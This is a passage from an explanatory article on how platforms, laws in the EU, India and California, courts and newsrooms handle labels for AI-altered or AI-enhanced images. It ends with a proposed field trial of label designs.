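Rijsbosch and colleagues found a higher overall rate, 61%, using a different mix of tools and platforms. In all three audits, the researchers posted content they had just made. A screenshot of someone else's altered frame is probably harder for a platform to recognise. Indicator ran its audits before the European Union's labelling rules began to apply, so platforms may have improved since.

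### One label for every edit?

Deng objects to putting the same label on everything an AI tool has touched, because a photographer who removes a stray object would be labelled the same way as someone who fabricates a scene. Honest photographers may feel falsely accused, and viewers who often see the label on trivial edits may learn to ignore it. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta was putting "Made with AI" on real photographs with small edits. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which is less accusatory but also less informative. Deng's evidence that people tire of warnings comes from pop-ups on computers, so it is uncertain how quickly they tire of labels on pictures.

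Deng suggests exempting edits that a model predicts people will hardly look at. This seems a poor test for news pictures, because a small edit that attracts little attention could still turn a phone into a pistol. A better test would be whether the edit changes the answer to a question someone might have about the event. Deng also suggests highlighting the part of an edit that viewers are likely to overlook, which suits altered frames better. Deng has not tested either idea on users.

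A graded system could leave compression and colour correction unlabelled, warn that AI enhancement may have invented fine detail, and reserve its strongest label for content that AI has added, removed or replaced. Software could often apply the enhancement warning based only on which tool someone had used. Applying the strongest label to a sharpened frame is harder because someone first has to find out what was really there.

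The wording of a label affects what people say they will do. Zheng, Gui and Ou (2026), in *Combating deepfakes*, tested warning labels on 317 social media users in China. Concrete wording made people less inclined to engage with deepfakes and more inclined to verify them. Red labels increased the intention to verify only when the wording was concrete. The study measured intentions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would actually verify a video. It also concerned deepfakes rather than altered frames.

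Generic AI labels had only small effects on belief in experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, and a video can still influence people somewhat even after a specific warning that it is fake. A concrete label for the Pretti frame might say, "AI sharpened this picture. Videos from other angles show a phone in his hand." A company could add the first sentence automatically, but the second would require a person to find the videos first.

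### Where the law draws the line

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative tools to add marks that software can read, and requires professional users to put a visible label on deep fakes. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. An altered frame can meet this definition even if nobody meant to deceive, according to guidelines the European Commission (2026) issued in July.

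The duty to add marks has exceptions for "standard editing" and for changes that don't substantially alter the material or its meaning. The Commission's examples of exempt edits include noise reduction, rescaling and "sharpening for enhanced clarity". Inserting or replacing an object requires a mark if it changes the picture's meaning.

These examples don't fit AI enhancement well. Sharpening a frame is an exempt edit, but a model asked to do it may draw a pistol into the image, which is an edit that needs a mark. The original may be too blurry for the company or the user to tell which has happened. Marking every output avoids that decision, but it brings back the problem of uniform labels if platforms display every mark the same way. World Press Photo's contest rules avoid the question by banning AI enlarging tools, whatever the result.

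The duty to add a visible label has larger gaps. It doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, and the guidelines expressly exempt deep fakes that such people spread on social media. A stricter draft from May would have required a label on private content that could influence political opinion once someone shared it on a platform, according to heise's *AI Transparency*. The duty also falls on whoever used the AI tool, so it doesn't seem to cover someone who only reposts the result. Many of the people who spread the Pretti frame would have had no duty to label it, even if the rules had applied to them at the time.

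Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July, gave companies with tools already on the market until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has ended. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is too early to know how much the rules have changed what viewers see.

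India's amended information technology rules, which took effect on February 20, 2026, also depend on whether an edit changes the meaning. They cover pictures and recordings that someone has created or altered by computer so that they seem to show a real person or event. They exempt good-faith enhancement, colour adjustment and noise reduction that don't materially change the substance or meaning. But they put more responsibility on large platforms, which must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label synthetic content. The rules therefore reach ordinary users whom the EU guidelines exempt. However, a user who believes that sharpening a frame only revealed what was already there may honestly say that the upload isn't synthetic.

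California's AI Transparency Act deals more with which tool made a file than with what changed in it. It requires AI companies whose systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in the pictures, video and audio those systems generate, and to offer a free tool for checking whether their system created or altered a file. Under a 2025 amendment, large platforms must also tell users when provenance data indicate that AI generated or substantially altered what they are seeing, which again requires someone to judge which edits count as substantial.

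| Rule | Main test | Who must act | Start date set in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, machine-readable marks | More than standard editing or a minor change | Providers of AI tools | August 2, 2026; December 2 for older tools |
| EU, visible labels | Would falsely appear authentic or truthful | Professional users of AI tools | August 2, 2026 |
| India | Looks real, and isn't just a good-faith edit that keeps the meaning | AI services and platforms | February 20, 2026 |
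| California, AI companies | Made or altered with the company's own system | Large AI companies | August 2, 2026 |
| California, platforms | Generated or substantially altered by AI | Large platforms | January 1, 2027 |

### Courts and newsrooms

Courts can demand an explanation of how a picture was made before a jury sees it. In *State v. Puloka*, the 2024 Washington triple-homicide case, the judge asked whether experts generally accepted AI enhancement. Forensic video analysts did not, and the judge worried that the enhanced video would lead to a trial within the trial about how the software worked. Under the test of general acceptance, a judge doesn't have to decide whether each invented detail is harmless. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling because it came from a trial court.

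In August 2025, the US federal judiciary asked for public comments on a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. It would require some machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony when no expert presents it. The rule might apply when a lawyer offers an AI-enhanced video frame without calling anyone to explain the enhancement. On the normal timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

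The committee drafting the rules also prepared a Rule 901(c) on deepfakes but held it back. Under that draft, a party who claims that AI fabricated all or part of an item would first have to produce evidence for the claim. If it did, the other side would have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. This would limit the liar's dividend in court, because simply saying "that's AI" would not be enough to exclude a genuine recording.

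Newsrooms have less time than courts, as MS NOW's use of the enhanced portrait of Pretti shows. The channel showed the picture on air and online without disclosing the enhancement, and later issued a quiet correction, according to the OECD's *MS NOW Admits to Airing AI-Enhanced Image of Alex Pretti*. That account is an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, so it is weak evidence for the details of the correction.

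Broader shoulders in a staff portrait don't change what happened in the shooting, so a rule that bans only edits that change the meaning of an event might allow them. That would be too lenient for a news organisation, because viewers expect a portrait to show what the person looked like. But since the channel had taken the picture from the internet, a rule against AI enhancement by its own staff would not have prevented the mistake. Staff also needed to trace the picture to its original source before using it. A watermark check could have helped, but finding no watermark would not have justified skipping that step.

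### A field trial of labels

A trial on a real platform could show whether labels change what people believe and share. Researchers would need several dozen altered frames from events where other footage had established the facts. They would randomly assign users to see these frames with no label, with a generic "AI info" label, or with a label describing what AI had changed and linking to the source footage. Everyone's feed would also contain genuine blurry frames and harmless AI edits, so the researchers could measure unwarranted doubt as well as deception.

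Leaving known fakes unlabelled raises an ethical problem. The researchers could reduce it by avoiding pictures that accuse a named person and by showing every participant a correction at the end. They should also assign connected users to the same condition. Otherwise, people who saw a label might warn friends in the unlabelled group, which would make the labels look less effective than they were.

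The researchers could use the platform's records to see who reposted each frame. If 1% of viewers normally repost one, the trial would need about 150,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 0.9%. Measuring belief would take far fewer people. The researchers could ask one sample of viewers a day later, and a different sample after a month, what the man in the picture had been holding. If 40% of people who saw no label wrongly remembered a pistol, about 1,500 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. Both sample sizes would have to be larger to account for connected users behaving alike.

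If the detailed label reduced these errors without making people doubt the genuine frames, that would be good evidence for specific marks. If the generic label made people equally suspicious of genuine and altered frames, it would do little besides spread doubt. If people stopped believing the pistol was real but kept reposting the picture, better labels would do little to slow its spread.
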